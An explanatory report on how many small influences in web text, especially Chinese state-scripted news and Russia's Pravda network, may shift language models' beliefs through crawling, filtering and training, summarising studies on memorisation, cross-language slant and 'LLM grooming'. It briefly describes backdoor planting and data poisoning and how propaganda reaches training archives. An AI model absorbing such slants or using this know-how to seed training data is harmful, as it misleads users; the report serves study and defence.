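# Aggregate drift in foundation models: how many small influences on training data add up

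## How text on the web becomes a model's beliefs, and what aggregate drift is

A large language model learns by predicting words in its pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the public web. Governments, political parties, companies, advocacy groups and individuals publish there, mostly for human readers. These texts may still affect how a model answers questions about a war, a company or the treatment of farm animals. Aggregate drift is a systematic change in a model's beliefs or values that many such texts produce together, though none of them would matter alone.

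Suppose ten thousand publishers each shift a model's answers to some question by an amount too small to measure. The combined shift might be large or close to zero. No study has measured it in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so any estimate has to start from what happens to a single page on its way into training and how the effects of many pages combine.

One such contribution is a nudge, a small amount of text that pushes a model slightly in one direction, whether or not its author intended that. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) describes an example. A volunteer group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made 125 edits across 115 Wikipedia pages, adding sourced material on animal welfare, within Wikipedia's rules, to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains and politicians. Further training on the edited sections cut a small model's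 perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on animal-welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4. But the edits made up all of the extra training text. In a real corpus they are a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and the experiment did not measure their effect at that dilution.

### The path of a web page

Few developers publish how they turn the web into a corpus, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.

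The first step is crawling the web, and many developers start from Common Crawl's public archive, whose November 2026 crawl alone holds 2.2 billion pages. Site owners can block crawlers, so the archive's contents depend partly on which owners do. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a corpus made from Common Crawl, for state-run and state-funded media. Among such pages in English, the share from outlets under state editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025 (using 2025 labels for every year), or from 33% to 82% with 2022 labels. Li and colleagues attribute the last steep rise, which began in late 2024, to sites opting out of crawling. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed far less. State media as a whole never exceeded about 0.6% of pages, but a corpus can still come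 to lean toward one side without that side publishing more.

Developers then filter the crawled pages. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, many of them repeat captures of the same page. Rules against spam, adult sites, garbled text, extreme lengths and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion. Filters can also remove text because of what it says. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes a classifier that removes "policy-prohibited data", and such a policy can tilt a corpus more than any publisher could, since it applies to every publisher's text at once.

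Deduplication is the main obstacle to influencing a model by repeating the same text. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained in the Olmo pool. A second pass removed near-identical pages, keeping the most recent of each cluster, and a third cut out repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion documents. Ten thousand copies of a press release therefore count roughly once, though ten thousand genuine rewrites would probably each count. Other developers are less thorough. FineWeb's developers compare pages within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can enter repeatedly. Li and colleagues found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, but only 58 million after removing repeats. Corpora also overlap. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), deduplication within and across sources removed 11.6% of all tokens, most of them shared between collections that came from Common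 Crawl.

The steps so far mostly reduce a page's influence. Mixing, where developers decide how much of each kind of text to use, can increase it. The Olmo team sorted its web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, trained many tiny models on different blends, and picked the blend with the best predicted benchmark results. That blend favoured science and software. The team then repeated higher-quality text more often. In one example from the paper, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. The quality classifier was trained on chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so a clear explainer presumably tends to score higher than a rant with the same message. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, which supplied 76% of its tokens.

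In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and each error adjusts the weights a little. Midtraining repeats this on a smaller, selected set of text. For Olmo 3, that set held 100 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion in pretraining, so a page included in it has about sixty times the corpus share (the fraction of training tokens) it had in pretraining. Its position late in training may also matter. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and adding them only in midtraining produced most of the benefit.

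Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's training data varied by stage. Brazilek and colleagues write that developers give Wikipedia extra weight, and many have, but it supplied only 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, less than one full pass through the available text. Question-and-answer text made from Wikipedia supplied 3% of midtraining. The pretraining copy dated from March 2023, so later edits could not reach the model through that mix.

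The last stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards. Raw web pages play little part in this stage, but it starts from a model they have already shaped. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, post-training weakened the effect of the added documents but did not erase it.

### Retrieval is a separate route

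A page can also change an answer without ever touching the weights, if a chatbot looks it up when the user asks. This is retrieval. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for the two purposes, GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search in ChatGPT, and a site can admit one while blocking the other. (Where a site admits both, one crawl may serve both uses.)

Retrieved text can strongly affect a model's answers. Li and colleagues asked four models which country various disputed territories belong to, and supplied articles from the claimants' state media with the question. The answers moved toward the claims of the country whose media the researchers had supplied. The models were not retrained, and without the articles they would answer as before. Conversation can also shift a model's answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports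 a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. That shift is far larger than a nudge to the training data would plausibly cause, and it comes entirely from the text of the conversation. Measuring drift in the weights therefore requires turning search off and starting from an empty chat.

### What counts as a belief or a value

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the full sense. For the study of drift, it is enough to define a belief as a stable tendency in a model's answers about what is true, and a value as a stable tendency in its answers about what is good or preferable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether this thinner notion of belief is useful. They gave each model 16 different prompts about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has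 kidney disease. Some prompts required a probability, others a decision or a bet. A single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, predicted the held-out answers well for the most capable models but much less well for weaker ones.

A single answer is not enough to show that a model holds a stable value. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions in a subjective task over five identical runs, at a setting meant to keep randomness low. The task was choosing an emoji for a tweet, which is far from a moral conviction, but the same caution applies to measuring values. Some beliefs are also more stable than others. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines stability as the fraction of a model's other accepted or undecided statements that can be added to the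 prompt without pushing the belief below its threshold. Beliefs about where cities are scored 0.88 on this measure, and beliefs about what medicines are for scored 0.71. Less stable beliefs usually changed more when challenged repeatedly in conversation, but whether they also change more in response to small influences in training is untested.

Researchers measure these tendencies in a few ways, including questionnaires and favourability ratings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. It collected 2,160 answers to each statement by combining 6 wordings with 12 prompt instructions and repeating each combination 30 times. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a model that answers inconsistently scores near zero. In a favourability rating, a judge compares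 two answers about a subject such as a government and picks the more favourable one. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to compare a model before and after extra training.

The third common method is paired choices, in which the model repeatedly picks between two outcomes and a statistical fit turns the picks into a ranking. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applied this method to 23 models and found that circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% in the largest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such rankings act as motives. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices in seven models. But when the prompt promised that good work would bring about a highly ranked outcome, the work was no better than with a low-ranked one in any of 28 combinations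 of model and task. Simply urging the model to do well improved its work in 25 of them. A shift in measured values is therefore a change in the model's answers when it is asked to choose, and its behavior may or may not change too.

### What drift is not

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so that the model otherwise looks normal. In experiments so far, a modest number of documents can be enough to plant one, and that number hardly grows with the size of the corpus. Drift has no trigger and may be unplanned. If it appears, it does so in replies to ordinary questions. Waight and colleagues liken the influence of state media to data poisoning, which means placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour, but add that this influence need not be intentional.

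Developers also change their models on purpose. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered its chatbot Grok toward a political topic. Someone makes a change like that on a particular date and can reverse it. Drift is harder to define, because a newly pretrained model has no earlier opinions to drift from. Drift is the difference between the model and the one that the same training would have produced without the small influences on its data, and nobody builds that second model at frontier scale.

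### Adding up ten thousand nudges

In the simplest model, N actors each shift a score by e, up or down. If they all push the same way, the total shift is N × e. If each picks a direction independently at random, most of the pushes cancel and the typical total is only √N × e, because the variances of independent shifts add. With N = 10,000 and e = 0.001 points on a 100-point scale, the total is 10 points when everyone pushes the same way and typically about 0.1 points when directions are random.

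If 55% of the actors push one way and 45% push the other, the surplus is 1,000 actors and the expected net shift is 1 point, with random scatter of about 0.1 around it.

| Direction of the pushes | Net shift | 10,000 actors | 40,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one way | N × e | 10 points | 40 points |
| 55% against 45% | 0.1 × N × e | 1 point | 4 points |
| Random and independent | about √N × e | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |

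A slight shared lean can shift a model more than a large crowd without one. At 10,000 actors, a split of 50.5 to 49.5 already produces an expected shift as large as chance typically does. The table overstates the effect of large crowds because it holds e fixed as N grows. If a nudge works through its share of the corpus, doubling the number of publishers halves the effect of each. The 55–45 split then produces a shift of 1 point however many people publish, while the random part shrinks toward zero as their number grows.

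Real corpora are more lopsided than 55 to 45, at least by document count. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, Ceron and colleagues classified 1.77 documents as left-leaning for every right-leaning one, or about 64 to 36. But we don't know how much each document influences the model, so we can't tell from their count how far the imbalance moved it.

The arithmetic also assumes that nudges are equal and publishers are independent, and the evidence casts doubt on both assumptions. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) estimated how models of up to 52 billion parameters would change if a given training passage appeared one more time. A small fraction of passages accounted for most of the influence, though each one's effect was still small. A nudge of 1 point from a single publisher would be ten times the random total from the other 9,999. Dependence among publishers also makes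 the random total larger. If the ten thousand are really 100 syndicates of 100 sites, with each site repeating its syndicate's line in its own words, the typical random total rises from 0.1 to 1 point.

The assumption that influences add up is even shakier. Many methods for tracing a model's output to its training data score a group of documents by summing their individual scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this ignores interactions and gives near-duplicates too much weight, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites several earlier results in which the sum mismeasured the group's effect. *Under the Influence* (2026) studied small models and picked phenomena that ought to depend on particular training examples, but interactions between examples still played a considerable part. Two campaigns on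 one topic may therefore have a larger or smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects. There may also be a share of the corpus below which a message teaches a model nothing. If so, ten thousand nudges would have no effect if their combined share were still below that threshold.

Finally, the arithmetic assumes that every page gets into the training data. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a question, with 5,000 publishers on each side, and a crawl or filter admits 60% of one side and 40% of the other. The first side then has 1,000 more publishers in the data, and the shift is 1 point, the same as from the 55–45 split.

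## Chinese state-coordinated media in training data

Chinese newspapers resemble the syndicates in the earlier example, where many sites repeat one line. On some subjects the central government writes a script, and both party and commercial papers print it as news. Each paper adds very little to a training corpus, but they all push a model in the same direction. In six studies published in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues looked for this text in an open corpus, tested its effect on a small model, and searched for signs of the same effect in commercial chatbots.

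The study counts two collections as state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries officially approved news. These collections cover only some of the ways the Chinese state shapes what people write. They cannot capture censorship, for example, because it removes text.

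### The text in an open corpus

For the first study, the team searched CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, whose Chinese part holds about 189 million documents. They compared the five-word sequences in pairs of documents, scored each pair from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical), and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants read samples of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying. By this standard, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, matched state-coordinated text.

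The share was far higher in documents that mention national leaders or institutions, where between 3.3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather stayed near the average. A model trained on such a corpus therefore learns about party congresses from text that contains official wording much more often than the corpus as a whole does.

Waight and colleagues compare the 1.64% with the 0.04% of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, a ratio of about 41 to 1. They also searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way and found matches in 0.13% of documents, which lowers the ratio to about 12 to 1. The lower ratio is fairer because it includes copies on other websites for both sources.

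The 1.64% is a share of documents. The share of tokens is probably smaller, because most matched documents repeat only some passages of the state text, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items. The two collections are far from complete, though, and the match rate was higher when the team used 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the main evening television news.

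Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include Xinhua and a news site of the Beijing party committee, but also the sites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. The researchers think most matches come from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese web, and fewer from crawls of the newspapers that must carry the scripts. A developer who left out every state outlet would therefore keep most of this text.

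Deduplication does not remove copied state media text, because two pages that share a passage but differ around it can both survive. CulturaX was already deduplicated, yet 1.64% of its Chinese pages contained such text. Li and colleagues, using a different corpus, counted only pages on state outlets' own sites, which made up 0.2% of Chinese pages. Copying probably explains much of the gap, though the two teams also used different lists of sources.

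### What commercial models have memorised

CulturaX is public, but the companies behind the leading chatbots do not disclose their training data. Their models do memorise a small part of that data, especially text that occurs often, so the second study tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorised phrases. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and about as many that are typical of the rest. They gave the models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

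Official Chinese is full of set phrases, so a model might complete a slogan without having been trained on any particular article. A harder test used 6,499 articles that had each appeared in at least 30 newspapers on the same day. The team took three consecutive sentences at random from each article and gave the models the first half. The models completed 37 different passages nearly word for word. One came from a May 2015 Xinhua report on an interest rate cut, and GPT-4o's continuation gave the correct new rates for one-year loans and deposits. Such cases are rare, but they are hard to explain unless the models were trained on the articles or copies of them. They do not show whether that training changed any opinions the models express.

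### Training a model on scripted news

To test for a change of opinion, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They did this separately with three sets of text:

- scripted news articles;
- news that the state controls but did not script, chosen to resemble the scripted articles in topic, year and length;
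- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX of similar length, excluding state-coordinated text.

Each version then received the same post-training, in English.

The experiment would show little without the two comparison sets. A model newly trained on thousands of Chinese pages might answer more favourably about China because Chinese authors write more favourably about it, and the comparison with ordinary web pages measures that effect. News about party meetings may have a favourable tone whoever drafts it, and the comparison with unscripted news measures that. Any further effect of the scripted articles comes from the scripting itself. Because the state also controls the unscripted news, this comparison probably understates the full effect of state control.

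The team asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the base model, which had received only the post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three sets of text made answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect.

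The paper gives an example from later in training, after 64,000 documents. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described the system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

A win rate of 80% means the shift was consistent, but not necessarily large, since a model that was very slightly warmer on every question would win every comparison. The experiment also differed sharply from commercial training, because scripted news made up all of the added text and came last in training, when new text tends to have the most effect. The experiment shows that these articles can change a model's answers, but not how much they do so when they are a small part of a very large corpus.

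The shift was strongest for questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text. It was somewhat weaker in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many of the same tokens, and weaker still in Korean. English answers changed too. This pattern suggested a test for closed models. If state media has influenced them, the same question should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English.

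### Commercial models in different languages

In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language each prompt was in. The assistants found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

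The researchers then used AI judges to compare more models on a larger set of questions.

| Model | Comparisons in which the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's more capable model favoured China more than its less capable one did. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

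Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese. In a sample of political requests that Chinese-speaking users made to ChatGPT, about half were for help with writing school essays or work documents, and 30% were for opinions or information. A slant in the answers can therefore end up in texts that other people read.

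The sixth study tested the idea on 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In such a country, the national press is likely to supply much of a model's training data about the country's politics in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's government in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the answers in the national language favoured the government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

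These models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing (2026), one of the paper's authors, repeated the main tests on current models. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable, relative to English, where the press was less free (correlation −0.89). Every model still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed many more of the memorised phrases, as expected of larger models.

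Messing also ranked nine current models by how favourable they are to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, was the most favourable in both languages, and some of the English answers that were spot-checked contained official slogans. Comparing a model's answers between languages would understate a slant like this one, because it appears in both.

### Rival explanations

Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone, and that each result could have a more innocent cause. They argue that state control of the media explains all six better than anything else does.

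An alternative explanation is that people everywhere may write more warmly about their own country in their own language, and models pick that up. The third study counts against this, since ordinary Chinese web pages moved the model less than scripted news did. But those pages come from a censored web, so they may not reflect what Chinese authors would write freely. The comparison of 37 countries is stronger evidence. If national pride were the cause, answers in Norwegian and Danish should favor the governments of Norway and Denmark, yet the freest countries show no such pattern. Still, countries with a free press also tend to be richer and more democratic, and a correlation across 37 countries cannot fully separate these influences.

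The evidence largely rules out a second explanation, that models are more positive in some languages or that translation changes the tone. GPT-3.5 showed no gap on questions that were not about China. In the international comparison, the pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States or China instead of the country where the language is spoken. The results also held with Spanish or Chinese as the reference language instead of English, except for one model with Chinese. Errors by the AI judges also seem to matter little, since correcting the fourth study's results with human ratings barely changed them.

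Post-training is harder to rule out as an explanation. It cannot account for the differences in the Llama experiment, because every version received the same post-training. But outsiders do not know how companies post-train their commercial models in each language. A company might train its chatbot to be more careful about Chinese politics when users write in Chinese. To explain the international pattern, though, such choices would have to vary with press freedom across dozens of languages, and it is hard to see why a company would do that.

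An accidental version is more plausible. Developers may do less post-training in Turkmen than in Swedish, and so remove less of the slant from pretraining. The slant would still come from the training data.

A government can add praise to training data and remove criticism from it. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, the researchers describe the problem as a lack of criticism of the regime in training data from countries such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam. The comparisons between languages cannot distinguish missing criticism from added praise. Only the Llama experiment isolates the effect of added text, and no one has run the opposite experiment of removing critical articles from a corpus.

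State control of the media has probably made commercial models more favourable to some governments, but nobody knows by how much. Measuring the effect would require training a second version of a commercial model without that influence.

### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintended. The timing supports this view, since the scripted articles appeared between 2012 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. They were written for newspaper readers. The machinery manufacturer whose site repeats an official phrase presumably wasn't trying to influence chatbots either. Russia's Pravda network is a different case because it may be aimed at chatbots.

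The Chinese case is therefore a partial example of aggregate drift. The contributions of thousands of sites add up because a single institution set the wording, which puts the case close to the top row of the earlier table. It is less informative about publishers with no common source.

The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a large amount of one kind of content, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country. A government can meet these conditions without being authoritarian or even wrong. The researchers also examined answers about 41 vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, and the results suggest that health authorities influence models in the same way.

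Influence that began by accident may become deliberate, because a government that knows its articles affect chatbots has a reason to publish more of them. State-owned outlets are well placed to do so, since they often do not need subscribers and can leave their pages free to read.

### Why small languages are more exposed

WorldStateMedia, a dataset that Li and colleagues released in October 2026, can be used to check the condition about rare languages. They matched outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of state and public media around the world, to web addresses. They then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. The dataset contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

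| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

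The remainder of each state-media share comes from independent public outlets or from outlets without a rating.

Much of the difference comes from how much text there is in each language. About 30,000 pages of state media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur text, while roughly a million make up only 0.2% of the Chinese. Adding another 30,000 pages to each would raise the Uyghur share to about 30% and the Chinese share by about 0.005 percentage points.

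State control can also remove non-official text, which makes official pages a larger share of what a model can learn from. According to the Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP), an advocacy group cited by Asianet Newsable, a ten-month internet blackout after protests in 2009 eliminated about 80% of Uyghur-run websites. The group says the remaining print outlets mostly translate approved Chinese narratives. China holds at least fifty media workers in prison, and nearly half are Uyghur, according to Committee to Protect Journalists figures in UHRP's *Press Freedom, Uyghurs, and Unquestioned Narratives*.

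The 17.8% does not measure Beijing's influence, however, because State Media Monitor now also rates the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Radio Free Asia, as state-controlled. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the station's Uyghur service led coverage of the mass detentions in Xinjiang, so the Uyghur share may include text from some of the Chinese government's strongest critics. In March 2025 the Trump administration began a campaign to dismantle the agency. If that leaves fewer of the service's pages online, the remaining Uyghur text could lean further toward Beijing even if Chinese outlets publish nothing new.

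In widely used languages, text from other publishers dilutes state media. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics concerning Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the extracted factual statements. They wrote that Crimea had rejoined Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. But state media is a tiny part of the English web, and a model can also learn about Crimea from newspapers, encyclopedias and private websites. A model has far fewer alternatives to state media in Turkmen.

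Li and colleagues' retrieval experiment on disputed territories also shows the effect of competing sources. When models could look up only the state media of the country associated with the question's language, their answers differed more across languages. When they could search the state media of every country with a claim, the answers became more consistent in all four models. They did not become more accurate, at least when judged against Wikipedia. Because retrieval doesn't change the weights, this is only weak evidence of what a more varied training corpus might do.

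Dependence on a few outlets does not necessarily produce a pro-government slant. A large share of the web text in Norwegian Nynorsk and Scottish Gaelic also comes from state-funded media, but these outlets are editorially independent. Models may still pick up the outlets' choices of subject and wording, which would be a subtler influence.

No one has measured how much these shares change a model's answers in Uyghur or Scottish Gaelic. A model might carry over much of what it learned in English, which would weaken the effect of local sources. The shares in the table are probably too low for political questions, because they count pages of every kind, including shops and sports results. Li and colleagues note that a comparison with news pages alone would be more appropriate. In CulturaX, official text makes up 1.64% of all Chinese documents but 24% of those with certain political keywords.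 State media may well account for much more than 17.8% of Uyghur pages about politics.

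## Russia's Pravda network and what reached the training archives

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Unlike China's scripted newspapers, the sites have very few readers, so some researchers believe their operators publish mainly for the software that collects text for chatbots.

The French government agency Viginum first described the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Software copies items from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them, and posts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or public figures. The sites, which carry no reporting of their own, include one aimed at NATO and another aimed at the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

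### How much the network publishes, and for whom

*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), from the US nonprofit American Sunlight Project, projects that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The project picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random, counted what each published over 48 hours in January or early February 2025, and scaled the total up to the whole network and a full year. Accounts of the network usually say instead that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The number appears in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model.

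Such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. One Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles. The sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The projection is therefore probably too low for early 2025, as the project says, but it may be too high for 2024. Pulse Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, put the network's output at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million for the year, and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. All these totals include many copies, because the same article often appears on dozens of the sites.

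The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for placing text online so that language models will absorb and repeat it. Its main evidence that Pravda does this is how badly the sites serve human readers. They have no search function, their pages scroll unreliably, and machine translation turns BRICS, the group of emerging economies, into "BRIKS". The US site received 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Of 67 Telegram channels linked to the sites, at least half had eight followers or fewer. Yet the operators optimize the sites for search engines, so they want some kind of software to find them.

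The project also lists two other motives, which could coexist with grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other publishers pick up their material, or to make a claim more believable by having people see it in several places. Automation could also explain the poor quality. Once software does the copying and translating, adding a site costs almost nothing, so the operators could have built the network without chatbots in mind. The project dates the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and treats this as evidence of grooming, but NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

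The evidence of intent is more direct for a different Russian operator, the Social Design Agency. Leaked files from the agency show a growing focus on targeting search engines and AI systems, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Whatever Pravda's operators intend, they can only affect a model's weights if their pages reach its training data.

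### From the web to the archive

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for those pages. Its *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site offers crawlers a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes it easy to copy in bulk, but the sitemap has been growing much faster than the archived collection.

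Despite the thousandfold rise, the 40,000 pages equal only 0.002% of one monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, and they accumulated over many crawls. At their peak, state media from all countries made up about 300 times as large a share of the English pages that Li and colleagues searched. Pravda's share must be higher among pages about the war in Ukraine, just as official Chinese text is concentrated in pages about political leaders. DFRLab writes that this concentration will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on Russian foreign policy, but its audit measured neither the concentration nor its effect on responses. The warning is more plausible for languages with little other text, but the 40,000 pages are all in English.

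Many archived pages also never reach a model's training data. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, about 8% of the documents that passed the first filters reached the final mix. At that rate, about 3,200 of 40,000 Pravda pages would remain. The real number would probably be lower, since the pages repeat one another and clumsy translations are likely to score badly with a quality classifier.

However, deduplication can remove a copy of an article and still leave its message in the data. If a pipeline keeps the latest copy, as Olmo's does, a Pravda repost could replace the RT original. Translation may help the network more, because deduplication will not match a Finnish translation with its Russian source.

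Developers can also exclude the network by name. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing domains under EU sanctions, including Pravda's. But a blocklist does not catch claims that have spread to other sites. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab and the Finnish group CheckFirst found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X add to posts.

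A website's design can determine whether Common Crawl captures its content. DFRLab also looked for sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. These sites load each article with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archived news pages that DFRLab spot-checked contained no article text. The crawler did save the full text of the sites' paid press releases, which are in plain HTML.

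### What a recited article proves

To find out whether archived propaganda had reached a model, DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. A base model has had no post-training, so it continues a text instead of answering a question. Like Waight and colleagues, the researchers gave the model the opening of a known article to complete. They tested propaganda from other sources because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its text. The test therefore cannot show whether Pravda text has reached the weights of newer models.

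| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 on supposed US biological weapons work in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site from the Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 archived pages | No recognisable article |
| News pages on Glassbridge sites | Empty shells | No recognisable article |
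| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on a documentary about the Iraq War | Archived as readable text | The release, almost word for word |

The Social Design Agency has run the Doppelgänger campaign since 2022, according to CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025). The campaign spreads propaganda across Europe, partly through advertisements on Meta's platforms.

The two recited texts, like the Xinhua report that GPT-4o continued, were almost certainly in the training data, as originals or copies. A failure to recite a text is much weaker evidence that it was absent. DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model trains on it. That is true, but the result does not prove that Meta left the site out. Models memorise so little of what they train on that Llama could have trained on all 10,000 pages without being able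 to recite any of them. Recitation depends more on how often a passage recurs than on the size of the site it came from. Even the 17 captures of the RT article may not fully explain why Llama could recite it, because Meta removes duplicates before training. Copies on other websites may also have helped.

A model's ability to recite an RT article does not show that it would repeat the article's claims in other contexts. A base model given the article's opening should continue with RT's text if it predicts well, whatever it would answer to a neutral question about the laboratories. A model could also pick up a slant from thousands of articles without memorising a sentence. Detecting whether the articles changed a model's answers requires a controlled comparison like Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, and DFRLab did not make one.

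DFRLab supports its warning with an October 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The study did not test whether 250 articles can change an opinion that a model expresses in ordinary answers. That is probably harder, because a claim about Ukraine usually has competing text in the corpus, while a backdoor's rare trigger has almost none.

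Sources disagree about how much non-Russian reporting competes with the biological weapons claim. DFRLab describes such reporting as scarce, but *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) treats the claim as a well-known one that mainstream media have thoroughly debunked.

### Two audits of chatbots that search the web

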